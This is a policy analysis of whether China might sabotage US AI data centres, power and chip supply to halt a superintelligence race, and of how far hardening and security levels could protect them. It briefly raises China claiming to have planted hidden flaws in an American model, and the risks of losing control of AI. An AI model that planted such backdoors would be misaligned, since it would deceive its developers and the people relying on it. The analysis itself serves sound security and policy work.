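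The 60% for a six-month delay also combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to do enough damage. For example, it could reflect an 80% chance that a frightened China tries and a 75% chance that it succeeds. The evidence on cyberattacks and long-range weapons suggests a lower chance of success, and Delaney does not count export controls, which are probably China's best means of causing a long delay. If the chance of success were only 30%, the overall result would be about 10%.

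However, the estimate covers only cases in which China attacks. If Washington expected an attack and slowed its AI programme to avoid one, the threat would have worked without any sabotage. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not give it a probability.

### What Chinese leaders believe about AGI

Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said at a think-tank event that if he were Xi Jinping and listened to what American AI companies say about their technology, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. He asked why, then, AI had not already done more damage to relations between the United States and China (Rinehart, 2025, *China's AI Strategy*).

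Perhaps Xi does not believe the companies. When the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI in April 2025, the official account stressed self-reliance and practical applications. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to be useful across the economy, much like earlier general-purpose technologies, and do not aim to achieve AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) similarly describes a strategy built around long-term development.

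*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is less categorical. It interprets Chinese policy through four different lenses and concludes that the truth is probably a messy, changing mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never.

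Some Chinese executives do talk about AGI as a turning point, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions. Other Chinese experts think larger language models will not lead to AGI and that an intelligent machine must learn by acting in the physical world. The journal American Affairs suggests that China's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy may reflect a sincere view of what matters, not just a shortage of the best chips.

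Leaders who hold that view would have little reason to attack an American data centre used to train a very large language model. Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more sceptical of language models than their American counterparts, and that if the sceptics are wrong, China may not understand what the United States is doing until it is too late.

Some evidence points the other way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A commentary in China-US Focus interprets a series of presidential orders and the Stargate data centre project as parts of one American strategy for leadership in AGI. Beijing may therefore not be reassured by the fact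 that private companies, rather than the Pentagon, are building the most advanced models.

Official statements are also limited evidence of what leaders think, because officials write them for the public. A government that feared American superintelligence might not want to admit it, and one that lacked chips would have good reason to praise applications that need fewer of them.

Delaney's 70% is a forecast of what China will believe when superintelligence is closer. It looks too high as a description of Chinese beliefs in 2026, but Delaney expects Chinese understanding of AI to improve greatly over the next few years. American companies are also giving Beijing more reason to worry as they automate their research.

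Patell and Guest argue that a strong enough fear of American dominance could lead to a preventive attack even if such dominance is technically impossible. They note that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group of RAND researchers at the low end.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, also at RAND, examines which conditions would raise or lower the pressure to attack. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) interprets their answer as saying that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma, because governments can hardly prepare for powerful AI unless someone explains it to them, but the explanation may make them more willing to fight over it.

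### Why a close follower might wait

China has less reason to attack if it expects to catch up soon after an American breakthrough. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese models at only two to three months, at most half Wildeford and Delaney's figure. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes China as an aggressive "fast follower" that trails by months and spends far less. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

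Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because it expects to be better at using the technology. It might also doubt that Washington could control a privately owned AGI. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, since China would be attacking the research it hoped to copy.

The weak point in this plan is China's shortage of compute. Once AI systems did most of the research, that shortage might leave China further behind, even if it stole the best American model. If Chinese analysts saw the gap grow from three months to six and then twelve, Beijing could go from patience to alarm fairly quickly.

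China's leaders might stay calm even then if they trusted their nuclear weapons. Fearon, also in Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of South Korea, the United States and China, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority in almost everything else has not persuaded it to disarm. If Chinese leaders reason as Fearon does, they would see a large American lead as unwelcome but not as a threat to their survival, and would have little reason to start a nuclear crisis to prevent it.

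### Recognising a bid for superintelligence

Even if China's leaders were frightened, they would have to work out which American project to stop, and when. Jason Ross Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, gives four reasons this would be difficult.

The things easiest to count from outside, such as chips and data centres, may be poor measures of AI progress. A better algorithm can matter just as much, and satellites can't detect it. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them, although American intelligence agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years.

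Progress could also come in bursts, too fast for spies to report and officials to respond. It could come from any of at least a dozen American laboratories, some of which spread their work over several sites. Finally, spying could make matters worse, because information that shows how close a rival is to superintelligence may also help the spy's own country build it. An American official who discovered a Chinese agent in a laboratory would find it hard to believe that the agent was there only to check on safety.

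Arnold thinks China could detect an American bid for superintelligence more easily than the United States could detect a Chinese one, since American laboratories have weak security and work in an open society. But even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose Chinese analysts investigate 20 suspicious American projects over several years, and one of them is a real bid. If the analysts recognise a real bid 90% of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 10% of the time, they should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false.

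China could wait for more evidence before attacking, but might then miss its chance. Arnold fears that each country would come to see missing a real warning as worse than causing an unnecessary crisis, because it could recover from the crisis but perhaps not from permanent domination. Each would also know that the other was thinking this way. The United States could have the same fear about China, since CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse when they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

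### Red lines and the time to react

David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a red line works only if a country cannot reach the dangerous goal without crossing it, and if the other side can monitor it and explain it clearly. He doubts that fully automated AI research meets these conditions. A model that is good at ordinary programming is likely to be good at AI research too, so a company could approach the line without meaning to. Developers struggle to predict what their next model can do. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, for example by giving it better tools.

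Abecassis also finds MAIM's reasoning circular. Its supporters say the threat of sabotage would give a country the leverage to demand inspections, but the country would need something like an inspection to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, though that would be ordinary blackmail, which governments have good reasons to resist.

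Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that deterring a country from developing a technology is generally harder than deterring it from using that technology in a particular way. Nobody can yet describe a superintelligence well enough to say which signs would show that a rival was about to build one. The United States and China have struggled to agree even on what human control of an AI-enabled weapon means.

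Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line does not need to be precise. Laws often forbid people to act unreasonably without listing every unreasonable act, and most people still obey them. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through regular talks about specific developments. If a line at automated research proved too late, inspections could help them enforce an earlier one with a wider margin of safety.

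Delaney gives a military example of useful vagueness. NATO countries have not said exactly what a Russian drone or jet would have to do for them to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. This kind of deterrence has limits, though, because Russian aircraft keep entering NATO airspace. An unclear threat may discourage large, sudden moves while allowing many small ones, and American companies are automating their research in small steps. The comparison with law is also weak, because courts have worked out what "reasonable" means over thousands of cases, whereas Beijing and Washington might have only one.

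Regular talks have become more plausible. CNAS reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion. A channel would not settle what China will tolerate, but without one China could communicate its objections only through public warnings or sabotage.

How much a clear line would help depends on the speed of automated research. Suppose Chinese intelligence needs two months to detect the research, leaders need one month to decide, and an attack takes another month to have an effect. If the research took a year to produce superintelligence, China would have eight months left in which to repeat the attack or negotiate. If it took three months, China would be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, which covers both cases. The faster Beijing expected the research to be,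 the more tempted it would be to act before the line was crossed.

### The record of preventive attacks

States have often sabotaged or bombed a rival's weapons programme, or thought about it. The best-known cases involve nuclear weapons:

| Case | Target's nuclear weapons at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The United States considers attacking China's programme, 1963–64 | None | No attack, and China tests a bomb in October 1964 |
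| The Soviet Union hints at attacking China's nuclear sites, 1969 | A few | No attack; China agrees to border talks but keeps its weapons |
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | None | Iraq begins a larger, secret programme |
| Israel bombs a Syrian reactor, 2007 | None | Syria does not rebuild it |
| The United States and Israel sabotage Iran's centrifuges, about 2009–10 | None | Iran replaces them and expands its programme |
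| Israel and the United States bomb Iran's nuclear sites, 2025 | None | War breaks out again in 2026 |

None of the states attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons, and there seems to be no case of a country at peace openly bombing a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme. Most of the states attacked did not give up. Iraq and Iran both continued their programmes after the early attacks, with more reason to hide them. This is evidence that China would not attack American data centres with missiles, and that one successful attack would not end the American project.

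It is weaker evidence about covert sabotage. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014, after North Korea had tested nuclear weapons. The attacks did not start a war, but they did not stop the programme for long either, since North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in 2017.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival over AI, but they treat the Cuban missile crisis as a possible counter-example. In 1962 the United States seriously considered bombing Soviet missiles in Cuba, then used its navy to stop further deliveries, although either step could have led to nuclear war. The United States took that risk to prevent a change in the balance of power, and China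 would have the same aim.

In October 1950 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, warned Washington through the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops crossed into North Korea. American officials largely dismissed this as a bluff. China then sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to fight American forces, even though the United States had nuclear weapons and China did not. The war shows that Chinese leaders have been willing to fight a much stronger country when they thought their security was at stake. But it took place next to China and far from the United States, so it does not show that Beijing would attack American soil.

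Desperation can have the same effect. Mueller compares a China facing decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, which attacked the United States because its leaders thought the alternative was even worse. The comparison makes a Chinese attack more believable, but it also makes an American retreat less believable, because the United States went to war after Japan attacked.

### Retaliation and escalation

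China would have to weigh how the United States might respond. Mueller thinks American nuclear and conventional forces should do much to deter any attack large enough to cripple the whole industry. Below some level of damage, though, nobody would expect a nuclear response, and neither government can be sure where that level is.

Threatening an equivalent attack on Chinese AI might not deter China. Mueller notes that a country losing the race might gladly give up its own AI projects if it could destroy the leader's, much as a chess player gives up a rook to capture a queen. To deter such a country, the United States would have to threaten something else it values, such as its trade or its armed forces. Such retaliation would do more harm, but Beijing might doubt that an American president would take such a large step over a damaged data centre.

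Washington has done little to remove that doubt. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the lack of a clear policy for deterring theft of American AI or attacks on it is a significant gap in US strategy. A president would probably respond to a serious attack anyway, but China would have to guess how.

The location of data centres affects this guess. Hendrycks and his colleagues want developers to build far from cities so that an attack would be less likely to lead to war. Mueller describes the opposite approach, where a country puts valuable sites near its population to make its threat to retaliate more believable. Remote sites make an attack less dangerous, but they may also make one more likely.

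Retaliation also requires the victim to identify the attacker. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a cyberattack or a fire might leave doubt about who was behind it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, people playing senior American officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled, and one of their greatest needs was to know who or what was responsible. In a real crisis with China, finding out could take weeks, while advisers argued over whether to wait.

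Secrecy has drawbacks for China too. Mueller observes that an attack small enough to hide will usually do limited damage, and enough damage to cause a six-month delay would be hard to hide. China also can't send Washington a message with an attack it keeps hidden, so the attacks that are safest for China are the least likely to make the United States negotiate, although repeated failures might still slow the project.

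Delaney suggests that China might only have to claim that it had secretly tampered with an American model. The developer could keep training, but the armed forces might not trust the model until somebody had checked it, and proving that a model has no hidden flaws can be very hard. The claim would carry some risk for China, because it would reveal that China was at least considering sabotage.

In his chapter, Fearon compares conflicts between countries without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. If the dispute escalated, China would probably care more, provided its leaders thought their government's survival was at stake and Americans saw only a lost technological lead.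 That would change if Americans believed that giving way meant living under Chinese superintelligence.

### Whether Washington would back down

Delaney thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that an American government could get most of what it wants from a settlement. China could make a settlement easier to reach by offering to limit its own AI development. If it attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would probably see the attack as an attempt to win the race.

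The offer would be more attractive if each country could check that the other was complying. If China does care more about applications than about AGI, it would lose less than the United States by giving up fully automated research. That might make Beijing more willing to propose such a deal and Washington more suspicious of it.

Several things could prevent a settlement. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians might call any concession weak, or an invitation to further blackmail. Washington might also think China was bluffing. Delaney notes that Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so it might have to cause real damage before anyone believed its threats. But that damage would make Americans angrier. Attacks on American soil in 1941 and 2001 both led to war, though neither attacker was a nuclear power.

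The Cuban missile crisis suggests how a government might give way without appearing to. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles in public, while the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. An American president could similarly slow automated research and cite its dangers, which many Americans already fear, without mentioning China. Outsiders might then never know whether the Chinese threat had worked.

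Promises from Washington could also reduce the pressure on China to attack, but Patell and Guest explain why these are hard to believe. The United States may have good reason to keep a promise today, but not once superintelligence has made it much more powerful. A future president may also want different things from the one who made the promise. Chinese leaders would have to trust future American leaders to give up an advantage that no country has ever had.

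This problem is less severe if Chinese leaders are unsure whether American dominance is possible, whether the United States is close to it, and whether Washington would use it against them. They would then need only enough reassurance to make waiting look better than war. They might also expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise would have to last only until China caught up.

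A 60% probability seems high for an open American retreat after an attack, especially one that killed people or blacked out cities. It is more reasonable for a quiet, mutual slowdown that both governments could present as their own idea. Both outcomes would affect AI development in much the same way, but Washington would find the slowdown far easier to accept.

### AI infrastructure in a war over Taiwan

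China could also attack American AI infrastructure during a war that began for other reasons. Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or pressure its leaders. Delaney agrees that attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting.

Most of these obstacles would then matter less. China would have reason to attack data centres that help the American military plan operations or break into Chinese networks, even if it did not believe in superintelligence. It would not have to decide whether a training run had crossed a red line, and it would have less need to hide its role. A delay of a few days, which would hardly matter in a race to superintelligence, could be useful during the first week of an invasion.

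Delaney's estimate therefore covers only part of the risk to American AI infrastructure. If there were a 10% chance of a war over Taiwan in some period, and China attacked American data centres or their power supply in half of such wars, the chance of an attack from this cause alone would be 5%, even if nobody in Beijing took AGI seriously.

Even in a war, Beijing might attack American forces in the Pacific but leave the US mainland alone, or use only cyberattacks there, for fear of escalating the conflict. The same fear kept Washington from bombing Chinese bases across the border during the Korean War, even while Chinese soldiers were killing Americans. Beijing would also have more urgent uses for its best hackers and longest-range missiles.

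Giving way would also mean something different, because China would be trying to make the United States abandon Taiwan and might have no demands about AI. A ceasefire could leave American companies free to resume their AI work, though perhaps without Taiwanese chips.

The two kinds of conflict could still become hard to separate. If Chinese leaders were already considering an invasion of Taiwan, they might invade sooner because they feared American superintelligence, while the United States still depended on Taiwan's factories. American officials might think the war was only about Taiwan and not realize that this fear had helped to start it.

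## How far the United States can protect its AI infrastructure

American companies could probably protect their AI infrastructure against criminals and most insiders within a few years. Keeping out a determined Chinese intelligence operation would take longer and slow the companies' research. Better security at home would not replace the chips lost in a war over Taiwan.

### Security levels

Discussions of AI security often use a five-level scale that RAND (2024) published in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each security level (SL) describes the strongest attackers that a system could probably stop:

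| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2 a company guards its data centres and keeps its software up to date. At SL3 staff can use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying, and at SL4 hardware limits how fast data can leave. A company at SL5 would store the weights, apart from copies in use, on a completely isolated network. It would also have eight independent layers of defence, compared with two at SL3.

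The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower security levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a major power's top-priority operation. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 at the time.

Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, estimated in *Security* that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. Both are outside estimates, since companies do not publish their levels. If they are right, the laboratories could stop most criminals but not Chinese state hackers. The estimates may be too high, because an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

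Better security can delay a company's work as well as raise its costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

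RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights, so a laboratory at SL5 could still lose its electricity or its chip supply. Many of the barriers to theft would also help against sabotage by keeping hackers out, but SL5 puts secrecy ahead of keeping a system running. For example, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix an urgent fault, which might help an attacker who only wanted to cause delay.

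Even against theft, the scale leaves a gap, because securing model weights does not stop a spy from learning research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable idea may be in source code, messages and people's heads all at once, and that a spy might learn it from a short conversation.

Thiergart's group wanted American laboratories to have the option of SL5 by about 2028. Sella Nevo, who helped devise RAND's scale, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wants the government to own them and to start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Even $50 billion would be about 7% of what the largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

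The restrictions on researchers may be a bigger obstacle. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, companies could already build very secure sites for running models with proven technology. But these sites would have fixed software, few outside connections and little physical access. That might suit an intelligence agency using a finished model, but not a laboratory whose researchers change their code every day.

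Companies also have too little reason to pay for this themselves. Nevo observes that a hidden flaw planted for a future war does not reduce a company's profits in peacetime.

### Standards, staff and suppliers

IAPS makes four recommendations to governments, including a security standard for AI data centres and more research funding. The standard would be written in stages, starting with current best practice and later covering sophisticated state attackers. Governments could require it in contracts, and companies could use it to reassure investors and insurers. As part of the research funding, IAPS wants DARPA to add two programme managers, one for the security of AI hardware and one for physical supply chains.

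IAPS's third recommendation is that companies report break-ins and near misses. OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a 2023 breach because it judged that the hacker had no connection to a foreign government, but a company may not have enough information to judge that. Finally, IAPS wants the Commerce Department to map the Chinese components in AI data centres and discourage companies from buying them. It urges governments to act early, because adding security to a finished building is harder and more expensive than designing it in.

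Work on the standard has begun. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026). The guidance is voluntary and covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to related work, although these matter most for preventing physical disruption. Speakers at a workshop that month presented a RAND standard for SL3 and draft requirements for SL5, according to its agenda (NIST 2026).

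The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) recommends adapting an existing, proven standard until one written for AI is ready. Even with a standard, decisions about how to contain an intrusion can be hard because, as FAI notes, lost computing time is costly. An operator who suspects that hackers have entered a large cluster may hesitate to shut it down.

No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Nevo cites the screening of nuclear plant workers as a precedent. But Thiergart thinks government security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which also employs many foreigners it could not easily replace. A faster check could catch some obvious risks, but not an employee recruited by a foreign agency after the check.

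Checking suppliers protects against components that arrive already compromised. An opinion piece in CyberScoop recommends that data centre builders check suppliers, avoid depending on one country and verify a device's built-in software before installing it. These checks are cheaper than replacing every Chinese part, but hackers can still break into equipment from a trusted supplier.

### Spare parts, dispersal and physical protection

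The times below are rough judgements and assume that companies or the government start now.

| Measure | Threat it reduces | Threat it leaves | Time before it helps much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Spies and saboteurs with access | Later recruitment, outside hackers | One to two years |
| Trusted components | Tampering and Chinese export bans | Hacking of trusted products | Two to five years |
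| Spare transformers | Long outages after damage | Attacks on many sites at once | Two to four years |
| On-site power | Grid failures | Loss of fuel, attacks on the site itself | Two to five years |
| Dispersal and multi-site training | Loss of one site | Shared software faults, loss of new chips | One to three years |
| Missile defence | Small missile attacks | Sabotage, hacking, large nuclear attacks | Many years |
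| Burial | Drones and most conventional weapons | Loss of power or cooling, hacking | Six to ten years for a large campus |
| Domestic chip production | War or blockade in Taiwan | Shortages of foreign tools, memory and minerals | Mostly after 2029 |

A spare transformer could cut the wait for a replacement from two years or more to weeks. But manufacturers are already behind on orders, so each spare that one company orders delays another customer. Sharing spares would reduce the number needed. If 50 sites shared a pool and each had a 1% chance of losing a transformer by accident in a given year, three spares that fitted every site would be enough in more than 99% of years. But the pool would run out if saboteurs damaged ten sites in one night, so a reserve large enough for accidents may be far too small for a war.

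Most AI data centres have backup power only for short outages, according to *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A site with its own gas plant could keep working through a long blackout if gas kept arriving. But gas turbines are scarce, so operators that have not already ordered one would face a long wait.

According to the American Security Project, the most reliable arrangement is to duplicate everything, including the AI chips, and spread important work over distant sites. A hospital system might justify that expense. An AI developer that kept half its chips idle, however, would give up the same computing capacity it was trying to protect. It would do better to run less urgent work at a second site and interrupt that work in an emergency to make room for more important work.

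Developers can also split one training run between sites, as Google did with its Gemini Ultra model in 2023, but this protects the run only if the software can keep training when a site fails. Suppose a run uses five equal sites, each with a 2% chance of an outage in a given month. The chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%, so the developer is worse off than with one site if any failure stops the run. It is much better off if the other four can continue at 80% of the speed.

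Protecting data centres would not by itself justify the cost of missile defence. President Trump put the cost of the Golden Dome system at $175 billion in May 2025, and few large American AI sites are within range of China's conventional missiles. The American Security Project estimates that data centres need an extra $2 billion of cyber and physical defences by 2030. That is about $20 million for each of the 99 large sites Epoch AI tracks worldwide, which might pay for better fences, guards and monitoring but nothing close to SL5. The $2 billion estimate is rough because it relies on a commercial guide to data centre costs.

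Building data centres underground would take too long. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that underground data centres take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones. If an ordinary campus takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten, a delay of at least four years. At the recent growth rate, the world's AI compute would increase roughly 40-fold in four years. Growth may slow, but a company that waited would still probably forgo more compute than China could destroy. A vault the size of a small room could hold copies of a model's weights and would be far cheaper, but it would protect only the weights.

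Making more chips in the United States would address the largest risk, the loss of Taiwan's factories, but it will help little until the packaging plants in Arizona open. Nevo also suggests strategic reserves of critical AI components. Finished AI chips would be a poor choice for these reserves because they become outdated so quickly, while transformers and minerals keep their value much better. If deliveries of compute double every nine months, a stock equal to one month's deliveries today will equal about a week's deliveries in a year and a half.

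### What the government has done

The United States still does not treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector, a legal category for systems whose loss would severely harm the country. A 2024 presidential memorandum lists 16 such sectors, including energy, water and communications, and gives each a lead agency. Data centres fall partly under several of them, so no single agency coordinates their protection. On 20 November 2026, *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) described lobbyists' ongoing campaign for a designation.

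Washington has done more to speed up the construction of AI infrastructure than to protect it. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan made data centre construction a national security priority. It also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, but the American Security Project found that these did not yet exist in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the White House issued an order on AI innovation and security on 1 June, and that two members of Congress drafted a bipartisan federal AI law around the same time.

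Other measures cover parts of the problem. The August bulk-power order lets the energy secretary block some foreign grid equipment. Under an April memorandum, agencies are to work with companies to counter foreign attempts to copy American models by querying them on a huge scale. Congress ordered the Pentagon to study, by December 2026, how to deter cyberattacks on defence data systems and the infrastructure they depend on. *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that the agency's plan emphasises supply-chain security but mentions AI only briefly.

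A 2015 law protecting companies that share threat information with the government lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then renewed it only until 30 September 2026. Companies that are unsure of their legal protection may share less, which works against IAPS's advice on reporting.

In August 2026 ARI proposed that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson 2026) explains that the designation would open up a range of federal services and resources. Under ARI's proposal, a lead agency would work with companies on security standards and identify the most important companies for extra help. Companies would have to report cyber incidents, and intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector. ARI also wants Congress to fund security research through DARPA and create a task force to audit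 AI data centres.

The government has refused similar requests to designate the space and biotechnology industries. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors, and that biotechnology's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI faces threats with no close equivalent elsewhere, including stolen weights and corrupted training data, and that many services depend on a few models. This is a good argument for special rules about models, but a weaker one for special rules about data centres, since a power cut at an AI data centre is much like one anywhere else.

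The strongest argument for a designation may be that a growing number of services would fail if the data centres did. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. As a result, an attack on AI companies could also disrupt hospitals or power networks.

Still, a designation alone would not keep hackers out. Energy, water and communications were already critical infrastructure sectors when Volt Typhoon entered their networks and stayed for years. Boguslaw objects that the industry's proposals would let AI companies and federal police exchange more information about American citizens. Many Americans oppose data centres for ordinary local reasons, so a programme that treated protesters as a security threat could increase opposition.

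### Would hardening make an attack less likely?

Hardening means making facilities and networks more difficult to penetrate, damage or disable. Supporters of the Resilient Equilibrium and Rideout strategies expect it to remove much of the temptation to strike. It could also make American leaders calmer, because a president who knows a laboratory will recover can wait to find out whether an outage was sabotage or a fault.

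Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that Beijing might take very strong protection of an American AI project as a sign of hostile intent. The protection would also hide the project's progress, and if it stopped covert sabotage, a frightened Chinese government might turn to harsher methods.

The concern about signalling is the weakest of these. Every AI company has ordinary reasons to stop spies from stealing its products, so good security is weak evidence about its other plans. Anthropic even delayed a model to improve its security, which a company rushing towards dominance would be unlikely to do. Security would look more threatening if a government project combined it with fully automated research and refused to discuss either.

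Hidden progress is a more serious problem, because Beijing would find it even harder to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary work. But leaving networks open to reassure Beijing would let Chinese spies steal from them.

If hardening pushes attackers toward harsher methods, it could make war more likely even while reducing the number of attacks. Whether it does depends on how many attacks it prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without hardening there is a 30% chance of mild sabotage, which leads to war 2% of the time. The chance of war is then 0.6%. Suppose also that with hardening only severe attacks remain, and that these lead to war 20% of the time. If the chance of a severe attack is 5%, the chance of war rises to 1%. If it is 2%, the chance of war falls to 0.4%.

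The years before the protection is finished could be the most dangerous. If Beijing expected American laboratories to reach SL5 in 2028, it would have a reason to use its access before then. Gradual improvements would be less provocative than a sudden, well-publicised programme, but would leave the laboratories exposed for longer.

The Cold War offers precedents both for and against hardening AI projects. The superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, which most strategists think made a first strike less attractive. But in 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. A hardened AI project resembles a silo if it only helps the United States keep up, but is more like a missile defence if it would let the United States escape China's nuclear deterrent. Beijing may not be able to tell which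 kind of project it faces.

The objections apply mainly to a race for superintelligence. In a war over Taiwan, the main effect of hardening would be to reduce the damage. This counts in favour of protection, because such a war is at least as plausible a cause of attack as fear of superintelligence.

### Protection that both sides can accept

Some measures largely avoid the dispute because companies would need them even if China were no threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves recommend security against terrorists and disloyal employees, which is roughly SL3. The American Security Project thinks Americans are more likely than foreign agents to attack US data centres, and reports that some opponents have already used homemade explosives. Storms and floods also threaten many sites.

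Backup copies, incident reports, basic staff checks and a modest stock of spare transformers help with these problems. A company can take these measures without hiding what it is building or suggesting that it expects a conflict with a superpower.

SL4 is harder to classify because it is meant to stop the routine operations of foreign intelligence agencies, including theft. A company could in principle stop at SL3 to leave China some access. But Nevo expects AI to make attackers with less funding more capable, so criminals may soon be able to do what only states can do now. Keeping criminals out would then require some of the defences that keep out Chinese spies.

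## What the vulnerability means for American policy

Better protection will take years, so the United States will have to choose an AI policy while much of its infrastructure is still exposed. How much that exposure should affect the choice depends on China's capacity to disrupt it. If that capacity is weak, China can take American developers offline for days or weeks. If it is moderate, China can delay American AI as a whole by several months, but probably only once. If it is strong, China can cause a delay of a year or more, or keep causing shorter ones faster than developers can recover.

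### Racing by private companies

The United States leaves the AI race to private companies and helps them by speeding up construction and restricting China's access to chips. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that President Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

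This policy works if China's capacity is weak, or if Beijing is not frightened enough to use it. Having several leading companies also limits what a moderate capacity could achieve. If the second-best American company is three months behind the best, an attack that delays the leader by six months sets the country back only three months, because the second company takes the lead. To cause a longer national delay, China would have to disrupt every company near the front, or something they all depend on, such as TSMC's factories.

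Barnett and Scher, who work on AI governance at MIRI, doubt that this "Light-Touch" approach can last. They expect governments to take more control as AI becomes more important to armies and economies. The approach is also weak in a crisis because companies have little reason to slow down to keep the peace. They pay for their own outages but not for a war that might follow. Beijing can't bargain with a company either, because no company can promise that its competitors will stop.

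### A government project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* recounts. Barnett and Scher see some advantages in a national project, because a single authority could impose safeguards and dangerous models would be less likely to spread to terrorists. But they think the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of a lasting bad government are high. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries without starting a war, and turn better AI into a decisive advantage. It would also have to stop its own leaders from using that advantage to seize power.

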